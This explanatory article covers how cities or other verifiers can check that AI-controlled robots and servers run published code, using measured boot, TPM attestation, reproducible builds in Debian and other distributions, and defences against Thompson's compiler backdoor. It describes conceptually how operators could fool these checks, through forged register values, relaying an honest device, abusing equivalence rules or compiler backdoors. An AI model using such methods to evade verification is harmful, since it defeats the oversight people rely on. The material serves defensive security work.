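# Verifying the code on AI-controlled devices with reproducible builds and minimal operating systems

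## How a verifier matches running code to published source

A reproducible build compiles software so that anyone using the same source code, tools and instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. In remote attestation, a computer reports which software it started and signs the report with a key held in its hardware. Together, they let an outsider check that a remote machine started a program built from public source code. Engineers developed both for ordinary computers such as PCs, routers and cloud servers, but they also apply to AI-controlled devices. These are machines whose actions are chosen wholly or partly by an AI model, such as delivery robots, cars, drones and servers run by AI agents.

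The delivery robot's maker has published the source code of its control software, which includes a rule that caps the robot's speed near pedestrians. The city that licenses the robot is the verifier, and it wants to know that the robot is running the published code. The company that runs the robot is the operator. It may have a reason to mislead the city, because the robot delivers more parcels without the speed cap. A hospital that sends patient records to an AI server has the same problem with the company that hosts the server.

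A verifier can't rely on the robot to report what code it is running, because an operator who can change the control program can also change the report. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, calls this the "Lying Endpoint" problem. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) describes the same weakness in antivirus software, which malware with equal privileges can switch off. The remedy is to have something other than the suspect software record what code is running.

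### Measured boot

The record consists of hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length number (32 bytes for SHA-256, the common choice). Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A hash of software taken before it runs is called a measurement.

A tampered operating system could report a false measurement of itself, so in measured boot each layer measures the next before starting it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a device with three layers. Code in read-only memory runs first. It hashes the bootloader, records the hash, and only then starts the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can do the same for the application. A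 tampered kernel cannot hide itself, because its hash is recorded before it runs.

No code runs before the first layer to measure it, so the verifier has to accept that layer on trust, along with the hardware and the keys inside it. Engineers call this part the root of trust. Osborn and Challener want the first code write-protected, so that nobody can replace it with code that always records the "good" values. Fedorkow and colleagues add that the chip that stores the record cannot be used to verify this first code, and that if the first measurement is false, none of the later ones can be relied on. The city therefore still has to trust the makers of the robot's chips and circuit board, but it no longer has to trust the operator's word about the software.

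On PCs and routers the record sits in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small separate chip whose designers aimed to add no more than a dollar to the price of a computer. The chip is passive and measures nothing itself. It holds between eight and twenty-four registers, each large enough for one hash, and software cannot write a value into them. All it can do is send the chip a new measurement *m*, which the chip folds into the old contents:

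`R_new = H(R_old || m)`

Here H is the hash function and || joins two numbers end to end. After start-up, the register holds a fingerprint of everything software has sent to it, in order, since the last reset. For this to be useful, Fedorkow and colleagues state, there must be no way to reset the register without running the first, trusted code again.

Many cloud servers keep a similar record inside the main processor. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that isolates one program or virtual machine from the rest of the computer, including the cloud company's own software, and can attest to what it loaded. Among the main designs, Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP report a single measurement of the initial code and data, while Intel's newer TDX has five measurement registers, four of which software can update while the machine runs (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues,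 2026, *They don't care about this*).

### A toy register

This example uses small numbers and replaces the hash with (10r + m) mod 97, which multiplies the register r by 10, adds the measurement m, and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 0. The measurements are 12 for the firmware, 34 for the kernel and 56 for the program. In the last column, somebody has altered the kernel, which changes its measurement to 35.

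| Stage | Measurement | Register | Register with the altered kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | | 0 | 0 |
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Kernel | 34 (altered: 35) | 57 | 58 |
| Program | 56 | 44 | 54 |

The final number differs even though the program is the same in both runs, because the register carries the kernel's difference forward. The result also depends on the order of measurement, and measuring the program before the kernel would give 48.

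The toy rule is insecure because anyone can run it backwards. An operator who wants to run the altered kernel and still have the register show 44 can calculate the program measurement needed. A program that measures 46 works, because 10 × 58 + 46 = 626, which leaves a remainder of 44. The operator can also leave the program unchanged and send an extra measurement of 86 after it, which moves the register from 54 to 44. A good hash function allows no such calculation, and with 256-bit values trial and error is hopeless.

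Hash functions become less secure, though, as researchers find faster attacks. TPM 1.2 used only SHA-1, which was designed so that finding two inputs with the same hash, called a collision, would take about 2^80 attempts. Osborn and Challener report that a 2005 attack cut this to 2^69, and that by 2013 the estimate was about 2^61.5. Collisions matter most when the supplier might be the attacker, because a supplier who writes both files can give reviewers a harmless one and put a harmful one with the same hash on the robot. For this reason, Fedorkow and colleagues recommend TPM 2.0, which can use SHA-256.

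### The signed report

RFC 9334 names the parties. The robot is the Attester, which produces Evidence. A Verifier judges the Evidence, and a Relying Party acts on the verdict. The city could be both Verifier and Relying Party, or it could leave the judging to a testing laboratory. An Endorser, usually the hardware manufacturer, vouches that the signing key is in a genuine chip. A Reference Value Provider supplies the reference values, which are the measurements a good device should report. According to Birkholz and colleagues, this provider is also typically a manufacturer.

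The exchange itself is short:

1. The city picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the robot.
2. The robot's TPM combines the nonce with the register values and signs the result, using a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The robot returns this signed report (a "quote") together with a log that lists each measurement.
4. The city checks the signature and the nonce, recomputes the register from the log, and compares the entries with the reference values.

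The log doesn't need a signature, because the city can check it against the register value that the chip signs. Suppose the robot started the altered kernel, so that its register holds 54, and the operator sends a forged log that reads 12, 34, 56. The city folds those numbers together and gets 44, which doesn't match the 54 that the chip signed.

The nonce stops the operator from replaying an accurate report from last month, but it does not make the measurements recent. If a robot has been switched on since March, the report it signs in June will include a new nonce but describe the software it started in March. Birkholz and colleagues make this point and also note that a device's state can change right after it signs.

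A cleverer operator could keep one honest robot in the depot and forward every challenge to it while altered robots work the streets. Fedorkow and colleagues defend against this with a second key that identifies the device. The manufacturer certifies both keys with the same serial number, so the city can tell whether the robot it is talking to is the one that signed the report. But Fedorkow and colleagues concede that a thief who moves a genuine TPM into a counterfeit device may produce something that looks authentic, and they advise owners to guard their equipment physically. That advice suits a company with routers in a locked room, but it is poorly suited to the robots because the operator under suspicion has physical access to them. When the operator is untrusted, the evidence is only as strong as the hardware's resistance to an owner who has time to tamper with it.

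When a robot reports to the city exactly which firmware it runs, an attacker who obtains the report also learns which known flaws to try. Birkholz and colleagues advise sending such evidence only to verifiers that the device has reason to trust.

### Secure boot, signatures and rebuilds

People often confuse measured boot with secure boot. Under secure boot, the firmware starts a bootloader only if it has a valid signature. Measured boot records the kernel and then starts it, even if it is malicious. Secure boot protects the robot from strangers who want to install software on it, but it sends no report to anyone outside, and it is little use against an operator who holds a signing key or can change the settings. Osborn and Challener call measured boot much more comprehensive. Many devices use both, and by convention one TPM register records the secure boot keys and settings so that a verifier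 can see which rules were in force.

Measured boot constrains a machine only when other parties act on the record. RFC 9334 gives the example of dangerous equipment, such as a chemical plant or a traffic system, that accepts commands only from a controller that has passed attestation. A TPM can also "seal" a decryption key to particular register values, so a machine that started the wrong software cannot read its own disk.

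A signature shows who released a file, but not what went into it. If the robot's maker compiles a special version for one operator and signs it, the signature is valid. It is also valid if an intruder slipped the version into the maker's build server or a government ordered it. A transparency log, a public list of releases that nobody can quietly edit, would at least show that the odd version exists, but only a rebuild shows which source code the file came from.

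### Four links from source to robot

Matching the code running on a robot to its published source takes four things: source code that people have read, a file somebody rebuilt from it, a prediction of the measurement that file should produce, and a signed report from the device. Poll and Meyer, in *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, describe this chain as the goal for cloud machines, and complain that today a third party often supplies the reference values with no way to audit where they came from. Wilde and colleagues likewise argue that attestation in trusted execution environments (TEEs) ties a service to a binary file but does not, on its own, assure anyone that the code in the file is trustworthy.

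It helps to remove the links one at a time and look at what an attacker gains.

If nobody reads the source, the maker can publish harmful code in a public repository, and every later check that the code matches will still pass. This is plausible because publishing code is easy, while reading it carefully is slow and expensive.

If people read the source but nobody rebuilds it, the maker can publish clean code, compile something else, and give out the hash of that other build as the reference value. The robot's report will still match. The slides of the talk, archived by FOSDEM, describe this attack and point out that every trusted software vendor is in a position to carry it out. The user can check that the file is authentic but can't tell what code is in it. The slides instead propose referenceValues = f(sourceCode), meaning that the source alone should determine the expected measurement.

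The third link, the prediction, is easy to overlook because a rebuilt file and a register value seem like the same thing. In the toy example, a verifier who rebuilds the program gets 56, but the report contains 44. To compute 44, the verifier also needs the firmware's 12 and the kernel's 34, in the right order. A verifier without those numbers might only check that the right program appears somewhere in the log. The operator can then run the genuine program on an altered kernel that, for example, feeds it false speed readings. Or the verifier might use the robot's first report as the standard for all later ones, which approves whatever the operator had installed on the first day.

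Without the signed report, the other three links verify only a file on a website. The operator can publish genuine source code, a file built from it and a correct prediction, but still run different code on the devices.

Few cities will want to compile robot software, and they may not have to. Wilde and colleagues note that auditing and rebuilding take more skill than most users have, and suggest that a small number of competent people could do the work and publish the reference values for everyone else. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from a foundation for open-source security, calls a reproducible build "verified" once independent parties have confirmed the result, which makes any deviation suspect. The FOSDEM slides are stricter, arguing that a company that rebuilds everything for its customers becomes the vendor they must trust, and that the real aim is attestation by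 the end user. Both positions seem partly right. Relying on a single rebuilder only shifts trust to that rebuilder, but several rebuilders with different interests are much harder to corrupt together, and anyone can repeat the work and expose a false value. This protection works only if somebody compares the rebuilders' results.

### Two meanings of "deterministic"

*Definitions*, published by Reproducible Builds, the project that coordinates much of the work in this area, calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the specified files. Engineers often call such a build deterministic, which can mislead readers when the software is an AI system, because the word describes how the code compiles and not how the AI behaves. A compiler can make a build unreproducible just by stamping the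 date into the file.

The other meaning is that the running program always does the same thing when given the same input. A program can have either property without the other. A robot's control program may choose among routes at random, or react to camera images that never repeat exactly, even though its build produces the same file every time. A pocket calculator always responds the same way to the same key presses, but its firmware may differ on each build because of that date stamp.

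Two robots that behave differently at the same crossing may well be running identical code, so odd behaviour gives the city only weak evidence of tampering. A matching build also does not let anyone predict what a robot will do next. Rerunning an AI model to check whether it gave a certain answer requires the model to produce the same output each time it runs on the same input, which reproducible builds do not guarantee.

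### Why a small system helps

An ordinary operating system includes thousands of programs that a delivery robot never uses. Each belongs to the trusted computing base, the set of all hardware and software whose failure could break the security claim. The FOSDEM slides show this base for a cloud machine as a stack: the processor and its microcode, several layers of firmware, the bootloader, the kernel and the programs on top. They then repeat the stack under a heading about *who* is in it, since the verifier also depends on whoever made each layer.

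A minimal operating system holds only what one task needs, usually a kernel and a single program, and offers no means of changing the system after it starts. This leaves less code to read and also makes the image easier to reproduce exactly, which may be the larger benefit. The final measurement covers every byte, so a single package that rebuilds differently prevents the whole image from matching. Suppose, for illustration, that each package has a 99% chance of rebuilding identically, independent of the others. An image of 10 packages would then match about 90% of the time, and an image of 300 packages about 5% of the time.

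A minimal image also makes the correct register value easier to predict. Fedorkow and colleagues observe that the early stages of start-up run in a known sequence, so there is a single correct register value, which the supplier can publish. Once a general-purpose operating system is running, many things start at once, and their order varies from one boot to the next. There may be no single correct value, and the verifier has to go through a log of possibly thousands of entries and decide whether each is acceptable. The bootloader can also make the value much harder to predict. According to GNU's manual for GRUB, the bootloader on many Linux machines, GRUB measures each file it loads and each command it executes, including commands from configuration files, exactly as entered. So a harmless edit to a start-up script changes the register. If an image has one kernel, one program and a fixed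 set of start-up commands, the verifier can go back to comparing the register with a single expected value.

### What a match leaves open

When all four links hold, the city knows that the robot started the program that people read. Fedorkow and colleagues state a similarly narrow goal, assurance that software and configuration were authentic and unmodified when the device started, and leave continuous checking of a running system out of scope. An attacker who exploits a programming error an hour after start-up can take over the program in memory without changing the register. A minimal system makes this harder because it has fewer ways in and fewer tools to use once inside.

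A match also doesn't mean that the program is any good. If the published speed cap has a bug, every matching robot has the same bug. Fedorkow and colleagues leave it to the device's owner to decide whether a correctly identified package is the right one for the job. Likewise, the city must judge the robot's program once it knows which one is running.

Two further gaps matter for machines that an AI model controls. First, the program may load things after it starts, such as settings, instructions from a server, or the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that largely determine how it acts). Unless something measures these too, an operator can replace them while the control program still matches its published source. Second, a robot usually contains more than one computer. RFC 9334 treats such a machine as a composite device. It gives the example of a large router whose trustworthiness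 depends on every slot, so each slot produces its own evidence and a main slot passes it on. Similarly, if a robot's motor controller runs its own firmware and reports nothing, a match on the main computer does not show how fast the wheels can turn.

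## Debian and why the same source gives different files

Debian is a free operating system that volunteers build around the Linux kernel, and Ubuntu and many other systems are based on it. Its developers compile programs that other people wrote and distribute them as packages, which are ready-to-install files. In an April talk, *Beyond Trusting Open Source Software*, Cascadian (2026) counted about 37,000 source packages with 380 million lines of code and said that about 96% of the packages rebuild identically, bit for bit. In May, Levsen (2026) reported in *reproduce.debian.net* that the figure was 97.2% for the next release, code-named forky, on ordinary PC processors.

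For a long time most developers thought reproducible builds were impossible. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) traces the history. The company Cygnus made its compilers and related tools fully reproducible in the 1990s, but outsiders learned of this only 25 years later. Bitcoin Core's developers did the same in 2011, so that nobody could hand out a doctored version that stole users' coins. The Tor Browser's developers followed two years later because they feared attacks on particular users. Both projects compiled inside a sealed virtual machine where everything was fixed in advance. This works but is slow, and it doesn't help when the build itself behaves randomly. Debian's developers took up the problem in 2013 and have mostly worked on the programs and build tools themselves, so that the machine doing the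 build matters less.

### One date, a different hash

Suppose the robot's control program is a file of four numbers: 20, 7, the day of the month it was compiled, and 31. We can hash the file with the toy rule from the register example, (10r + m) mod 97. The maker compiles the program on 18 May, and the city rebuilds it on 25 May.

| Number in the file | Maker's build | City's rebuild |
|---|---|---|
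| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 7 | 13 | 13 |
| Day (18 or 25) | 51 | 58 |
| 31 | 56 | 29 |

The maker's file has the hash 56, the program measurement used earlier, while the city's file has the hash 29. The city therefore expects the robot's register to end at 17, but the robot reports 44. The date doesn't affect what the robot does, but the city can't tell this mismatch from one caused by the maker removing the speed cap. The same happens with SHA-256, where even a one-character change gives an unrelated hash.

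*Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (Nanni, Malka and colleagues, 2026) describes two builds of an Android Bible-reading app from the same source revision. They differed because the app's version text included the time of compilation, which was 2 May 2021 for one build and 30 May for the other.

The best remedy is to leave the date out. If a program needs one, build tools can usually take it from a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH. It holds a time in seconds since the start of 1970, so midnight UTC on 18 May 2026 is 1779062400. Debian takes the value from the latest entry in the package's list of changes. A tool that supports the setting writes this time instead of reading the clock, so both builds in the example would contain 18 and hash to 56. For file timestamps, the Reproducible Builds specification suggests clamping, which replaces any time later than the value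 with the value itself, because later times came from the build. Earlier times came with the source and stay as they are.

Some developers instead use libfaketime, a library that gives a false time to any program that reads the clock. The Reproducible Builds project warns that it interacted badly with parallel compilation in the Tor Browser build and caused a reproducibility problem.

Timestamps are the most common cause, at least by one count. Drexel and colleagues report that they accounted for 127 of the 422 kinds of problem (30%) that Debian's developers had catalogued by November 2023. Reproducible Builds was still listing new timestamp entries in the catalogue in July 2026, for a tool that writes the build date into release notes and for a font editor whose output depends on the time zone.

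### Paths, order, chance and leftover memory

Compilers often write the source folder's path into the program so that error messages and debugging tools can point to the right line. If the maker compiled in /home/anna/robot and the city compiles in /srv/rebuild, the two files differ. GCC, the main free compiler, now has options that replace the start of the path with fixed text. A cruder fix is to rebuild in a folder with the same path. Paths made up 16% of the catalogue in 2023.

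File order is a less obvious cause of differences. Linux gives programs the files in a folder in whatever order the file system stores them, which can vary between two disks with the same contents. A build that joins the files in that order can therefore produce different output on each disk. Sorting the list first fixes this if everyone sorts the same way, but sort order depends on the locale (the computer's language and region settings). The plain "C" locale puts all capital letters before lowercase ones, so Wheel.c comes before brake.c, while an English locale usually puts brake.c first. The locale can also change month names and decimal points, so build scripts set the same locale for everyone before they sort or print anything.

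A package is an archive, and tar, the standard archive format on Linux, records each file's owner, permissions and time of last change along with its contents. If Anna's account is number 1000 on the maker's machine and the city engineer's is number 1001, their archives differ even when the contents of every file are the same. Builders can avoid such differences by having tar write a fixed owner and fixed permissions, sort the entries and clamp the times. As recently as April 2026, Reproducible Builds listed a patch to make GNU's binutils, a basic set of build tools, use SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH in the header of one archive format.

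Most builds run many jobs at once, and the order in which they finish varies from run to run. This can change the output when jobs add their results to a shared file or number items as they go. The order doesn't matter if each job writes its own file and a later step joins the files in a fixed order. Otherwise, developers either sort the results after all jobs have ended or run the affected step on a single core, which takes longer.

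Some compilers use random numbers to make unique names for internal parts of a program. Some languages also shuffle their internal tables on every run, to defend against attackers who choose inputs that slow a program down. If a build tool writes out such a table, the order changes with each build. Developers can fix these problems by giving the random generator a fixed starting number, or by sorting the data before writing it. In April 2026, the developer kpcyrd found a harder case in Rust programs that deliberately embed random bytes as a secret seed for the same defence. As kpcyrd pointed out, everyone who downloads the compiled program gets the same seed, so it protects nobody. Drawing the seed when the program starts would make the build reproducible and keep the seed secret.

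Compilers can also tune a program for the processor they are running on. GCC's "native" setting uses the newest instructions that processor supports, so the same source can give different programs on newer and older machines. Some mathematical libraries time several versions of a routine during the build and keep the fastest, so other work running on the machine can change the result. Builders can avoid these differences by naming a fixed target processor. This can make the program slower, which matters for the heavy arithmetic in AI models, so some libraries include several versions of each routine and choose among them when the program runs.

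The last common cause is a programming error. For example, a build tool might reserve 16 bytes of memory for a record, fill in 12, and write all 16 to the file. The last four bytes contain whatever was in memory before, which can differ between builds. Setting the memory to zero first removes the difference and stops the tool from leaking other data into a public file.

### Build records and diffoscope

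All these remedies assume that the rebuilder uses the same compiler and libraries as the original builder. A newer compiler usually gives a different file, so the rebuilder needs a record of what was installed. Debian's build servers write this record, called a .buildinfo file, for every package. It lists the source, the hashes of the finished packages, and the exact version of every package present during the build. Debian's developers designed the format in 2014, and Levsen compares it to the "software bill of materials" that governments now ask suppliers for. Rebuilding tools read the record, fetch those old versions from an archive that holds every Debian package since 2005, install them in a clean system, and compile the source.

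The record is useful even to people who never rebuild anything. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, notes that if a build tool is found to have been compromised, the records show which packages came from it. Most AI software is written in Python, but PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, has no defined way to do reproducible builds, according to Cannon. Even finding the right source for a PyPI package can be hard. The July report from Reproducible Builds describes a study by Li and colleagues of 2,984 popular PyPI packages, in which matching releases to source revisions by their version labels failed for 15%.

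A robot maker who assembles a system image from Debian packages can run into a similar problem, because the install command fetches whatever versions are current. An image built in June therefore contains different software from one built in May. Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH* explains that Debian's package installer does not read the SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH setting by itself, and recommends a script that points the installer to the archive as it stood on the chosen date.

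When a rebuild still doesn't match, the hashes don't show why, so Debian's developers wrote diffoscope. It opens both files, unpacks any archives, including nested ones, and turns compiled code and other binary formats into readable text. It then shows the two versions side by side. For the Bible app, the reader sees two lines that differ only in the date. Cascadian lists Android apps, disk images, compiled programs, PDF files and firmware images among the formats diffoscope can open.

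Other tools deliberately trigger differences to catch them before users do. Reprotest builds a program twice under different conditions and, if the results differ, narrows down which condition was responsible. Disorderfs is a file system that returns folder listings in a jumbled order, which immediately exposes build steps that fail to sort them. Even with these tools, Drexel and colleagues call the work manual and very time-consuming.

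### Laboratory tests and rebuilds of shipped packages

Debian publishes two reproducibility percentages. One comes from a test laboratory that, since 2015, has built each package twice, changing things such as the date and the path between builds, and compared the results. This finds builds whose output depends on those conditions. The laboratory does not check the file that users download, so it would not detect a back door that an intruder on Debian's build server had added to that file.

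The newer service, reproduce.debian.net, started in 2024. For each package that Debian distributes, it recreates the original build conditions from the .buildinfo file, rebuilds the package, and compares the result with the distributed file. A city checking a robot needs this kind of test, because the robot's measurement comes from the file that the maker shipped.

| Debian release, PC processors | Built twice in the laboratory | Shipped packages rebuilt |
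|---|---|---|
| trixie (2025) | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| forky (in preparation) | 95.4% | 97.2% |

The laboratory figures come from the live pages of Reproducible Builds for trixie and forky, and the others from Levsen's talk. Either test can be the harder one to pass. A package that embeds its build path fails when the laboratory changes the path, but passes when the rebuilder copies the original path from the record. A package can also pass in the laboratory and fail the rebuilder's test because the record is incomplete. The columns count slightly different things. The laboratory figures include packages that don't compile, and the rebuilding service counts packages without processor-specific code separately (91.7% for trixie and 98.3% for forky).

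Trixie's security updates are reproducible less often. Levsen gives a rate of 82.7% on PC processors, though only 15 source packages account for the failures. These are the updates a city would most want to check quickly, since operators have good reason to install them at once.

Since 2017 Debian's policy has said that packages *should* build reproducibly. The Debian Release Team's *bits from the release team* (May 2026) announced that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". New versions of Debian software wait in a holding area before they enter "testing", the collection that becomes the next release. The software that controls this step now blocks any new package that the rebuilding service cannot reproduce, and any existing package that is no longer reproducible.

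According to Levsen's slides, the rule lets packages that were already unreproducible stay for now. The team can also make exceptions on request and ignore the results for some processor types. Levsen proposes aiming for zero unreproducible packages in the release after forky, and calls reaching 100% "a political decision and nothing technical". Drexel and colleagues had similarly argued that a large distribution could reach 100% only by deciding not to package some software, because some programs have no maintainer to fix them and a few developers refuse reproducibility on principle.

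For a single device, the percentage across all of Debian matters less than whether the packages on that device are reproducible. In Levsen's example, a computer has 2,268 packages, of which 60 are not reproducible. Although the other 97.35% are, nobody could rebuild an exact disk image of that computer. Smaller systems can already reach 100%. In June 2026, Reproducible Builds reported that every package in Debian's basic container image, a stripped-down system for running a single program, was reproducible, and that outsiders could reproduce Debian's installer for the first time. The same report describes repro-threshold, a tool that installs a package only if two independent rebuilders have confirmed it and everything it depends on.

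### Rebuilders in Arch Linux, F-Droid and Nix

Levsen, who runs much of Debian's effort, asked the audience whether they really wanted to put all their trust in one person and invited them to set up their own rebuilders.

Drexel and colleagues independently rebuilt the packages of Arch Linux, another volunteer distribution. Their server checks for new packages every five minutes and hands them to worker machines, which rebuild each one and label it good, bad or unknown. Good packages stay good until a new version appears. The server retries bad ones after a week and then at longer and longer intervals, so that repeated failures don't delay new packages. The first pass through the collection used two virtual machines with 64 GB of memory each. After that, a refurbished desktop PC with 16 GB could do most of the rebuilding, though the largest packages need at least 32 GB. A university department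 or a city could therefore run an independent check on a whole distribution.

The verifier soon found mismatches. Sixteen packages related to Certbot, which millions of website operators use to obtain security certificates, did not match. The build script installed its dependencies before updating its own version number, so it used the old number to choose the version of one library. The published instructions called for the new number, so anyone who followed them got a different file. The team also traced a mismatch in fwupd, the standard Linux program for updating device firmware, to a timestamp in the header of a compressed file. Fwupd's developers accepted the team's correction, which fixed the problem for every distribution that uses the program. Drexel and colleagues give no overall success rate for their server. Arch's rate in the project's test laboratory was 75.8% in November 2023,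 when Debian's was 95.2%.

Rebuilding old software raises a different problem. F-Droid is an app store that compiles open-source Android apps itself. For some apps, it also compares its result with the developer's own build and publishes the app only if the two match, so users know that two independent builders got the same result. Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions from 2018 to 2026 that F-Droid had confirmed as reproducible. F-Droid had kept no record of the build environment, so the team used each app's publication date to infer the right versions of Debian and Java.

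Nanni and colleagues compiled 15,831 versions, or 83.7% of the original set. Of these, 94% still matched bit for bit, so about 79% of the set passed both steps. Missing libraries caused 76% of the failed builds, usually because an outside website had stopped offering them, and missing source code caused another 10%. Only around half of the versions about five years old could still be tested. A robot may stay in service longer than that, and a city that wants to rebuild the robot's software after an accident will need copies of every library and compiler that the maker used. Nanni and colleagues recommend archiving everything and recording the exact versions.

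Nix is a package system designed around that idea. Each package has a recipe that names all its inputs exactly, and Nix identifies the recipe by its hash. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, studied over 709,000 builds of Nix packages from 2017 to 2023 and recompiled more than 99% of them. The share that matched bit for bit ranged from 69% to 91% over the period, and a later report by the same researchers found up to 93% for 2024. Exact records almost eliminate the problem of missing libraries, but they don't stop a build from writing the date into its output, which caused about 15% of the mismatches.

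Nix has more than 80,000 packages, too many for one rebuilder to check easily. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) presents a tool that spreads the work among users. After each build, the tool signs the hash of the recipe together with the hash of the result and sends them to a central server. If two people report different results for the same recipe, something in the build varies or somebody has tampered with it. The trial version has collected more than 150,000 reports. Malka and Engelen list the reliance on one server as a limitation. The server's operator could hide a report but could not forge one, because each builder signs its own.

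None of these rebuilders would notice a back door that came from a compiler they all share, which is a separate problem.

### Signatures inside files

Some files can never match in a simple rebuild because they contain a digital signature. Only the holder of the private key can make the signature, and the maker can't give that key to the city. Android apps, Linux kernel modules and the programs that start a PC all carry such signatures.

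Keeping the signature in a separate file avoids the problem. In 2014, a Debian developer proposed putting signatures inside packages. Wise (2014), in *concrete steps for improving apt downloading security and privacy*, objected that a package's hash would then depend on who had signed it. Detached signatures let several people sign a package without changing it.

Detached signatures don't suit every file. In *Just strip the signature before comparing the rebuilt artifacts?*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, dbnichol (2025) argued that an embedded signature can never get separated from its data or out of date, which prevents a whole class of errors. Another reader added that the software that loads kernel modules and PC start-up programs cannot use detached signatures.

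For those files, Reproducible Builds' *Embedded signatures* describes a way to copy the signature in. The maker builds the program unsigned, signs it, and publishes the signature as a small file next to the source. The city builds the same unsigned program and inserts the published signature. If the two unsigned builds match, the result is identical to the maker's signed file. Lunar (2015) proposed the same for Debian's kernel, with one source package for the kernel and a second containing only the signatures, so that anyone can rebuild both exactly. Before signing, the signers could also rebuild the kernel on other machines to check that nobody had broken into the build server.

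A rebuilder can also strip the signature from the shipped file and compare the rest, but this can miss differences in behavior because an Android app can look up who signed it and act accordingly. *Clarify Android/apk situation in docs/embedded-signatures/*, a request to correct the project's documentation, notes that an app from a particular developer may get extra privileges, and that apps with the same signer may be able to read each other's private data. Hoffmann (2020), in *Embedded signatures discussion*, concludes that two apps that are identical apart from the signature may well behave differently. Copying the signature avoids this problem because the comparison covers the whole file.

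An image that contains secret keys is also hard to reproduce. In April 2026 Arch Linux released a container image that anyone can reproduce bit for bit, but its developers had to remove the package manager's keys to make this possible, so users have to create new ones before they can install more software. A robot's secret keys also have to stay outside the image that the city rebuilds.

### Bit-for-bit identity and equal behaviour

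Some researchers think requiring identical files is too strict. Two files that differ only in a date do the same thing, so rejecting one seems to waste time. Nanni and colleagues cite a 2022 study of Android system software by Pöll and Roland, who judged perfect identity too hard to achieve there and proposed "accountable builds", which permit legitimate differences.

The numbers for Python support this view. In *No Snake Oil*, summarised in the July report from Reproducible Builds, Dietrich and colleagues studied 12,180 popular PyPI releases with two automatic rebuilding tools. Only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's were identical to the published package. The researchers then wrote a program that uses rules for harmless differences to convert both packages to a standard form before comparing them. Among rebuilds that started from equivalent source, 60.2% and 78.9% were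 equivalent to the published package by this test. A verifier that required identical files would have rejected most of those.

The main reply is that a hash match is all or nothing, and a mismatch doesn't show whether the difference is harmless. Drexel and colleagues point out that one bit can separate safe from unsafe software, and cite a 2002 flaw in the remote-login program OpenSSH in which a number was off by one. In the robot's program, speed caps of 6 km/h and 22 km/h differ by one bit (00110 and 10110).

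No general method can decide whether two programs always behave the same, so verifiers cannot rely on checking behaviour directly. Tools that accept "equivalent" files work from a list of differences to ignore, and a dishonest maker can study the list. Suppose the tool ignores build dates. The maker can publish source code that reads the program's own build date and drops the speed cap if the day is an even number. Builds from odd and even days would then pass as equivalent but drive at different speeds. A reviewer might catch this in the source, but would have to know which differences the tool ignores. According to the project's documentation, any such tool must be very easy to audit, because it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

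Strict comparison has also revealed faults that a looser one could have missed. The Certbot mismatch came from a real packaging error. In August 2025, Reproducible Builds reported that a package had stopped being reproducible, which led to the discovery of a problem with the security policies of AppArmor, which limits what Linux programs may do.

Tolerant comparison still seems useful for software that isn't yet reproducible. It can sort thousands of mismatches into those that need a human's attention and those that probably don't, and for most Python packages the alternative today is no check. But it works poorly with remote attestation, because a robot's register holds the hash of the exact file that started. The city would have to accept the maker's hash based on the comparison tool's result.

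Cleaning the build before release gives much of the benefit without the extra trust. Debian's strip-nondeterminism tool removes known harmless differences from a finished build. If the maker runs it before shipping and the city runs it after rebuilding, the cleaned file is the one on the robot, and the city can go back to comparing hashes.

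## Guix, StageX and where the compiler comes from

When the city rebuilds the robot's program, it normally uses the same compiler as the maker. If that compiler adds a back door to the program, it adds the same one both times, and the two files match. Debian's rebuilders have the same problem, because they install the compiler that the build record lists. Reading the robot's source code won't reveal the back door either, because the source code doesn't contain it.

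Reading the compiler's source and compiling a fresh compiler from it would not be enough for the city. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, explained why in 1984.

### Thompson's attack

Thompson (1984) built the attack in three steps in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The first is to write a program that prints its own source code, an old student puzzle. Such a program can also carry and print any amount of extra text.

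The second step concerns compilers that compile themselves. Programmers usually write a C compiler in C, so each version needs an older one to compile it. In C, the characters \n stand for a new line. The compiler's source can define \n as \n, because the older compiler already contains the number for that character. To add \v for a vertical tab, which no existing compiler accepts, a programmer first writes its number, 11, into the source, compiles it and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 with \v. Every later compiler gets the number from the one before it, even though the source no longer contains it.

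In the third step, Thompson did the same with malicious code. He changed the C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result also accepted a password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second one, which detected when the compiler was compiling itself and put both changes into the new compiler. He compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted both changes from the source. After that, recompiling either program from its clean source restored the back door.

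A robot maker's compiler could similarly turn a speed cap of 6 km/h into 22. The city would read 6 in the source, rebuild the program and get a perfect match.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Thompson had also altered the disassembler, a tool for inspecting compiled code, to hide the change. Karger and Schell had described the idea earlier, in a 1974 security review of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force.

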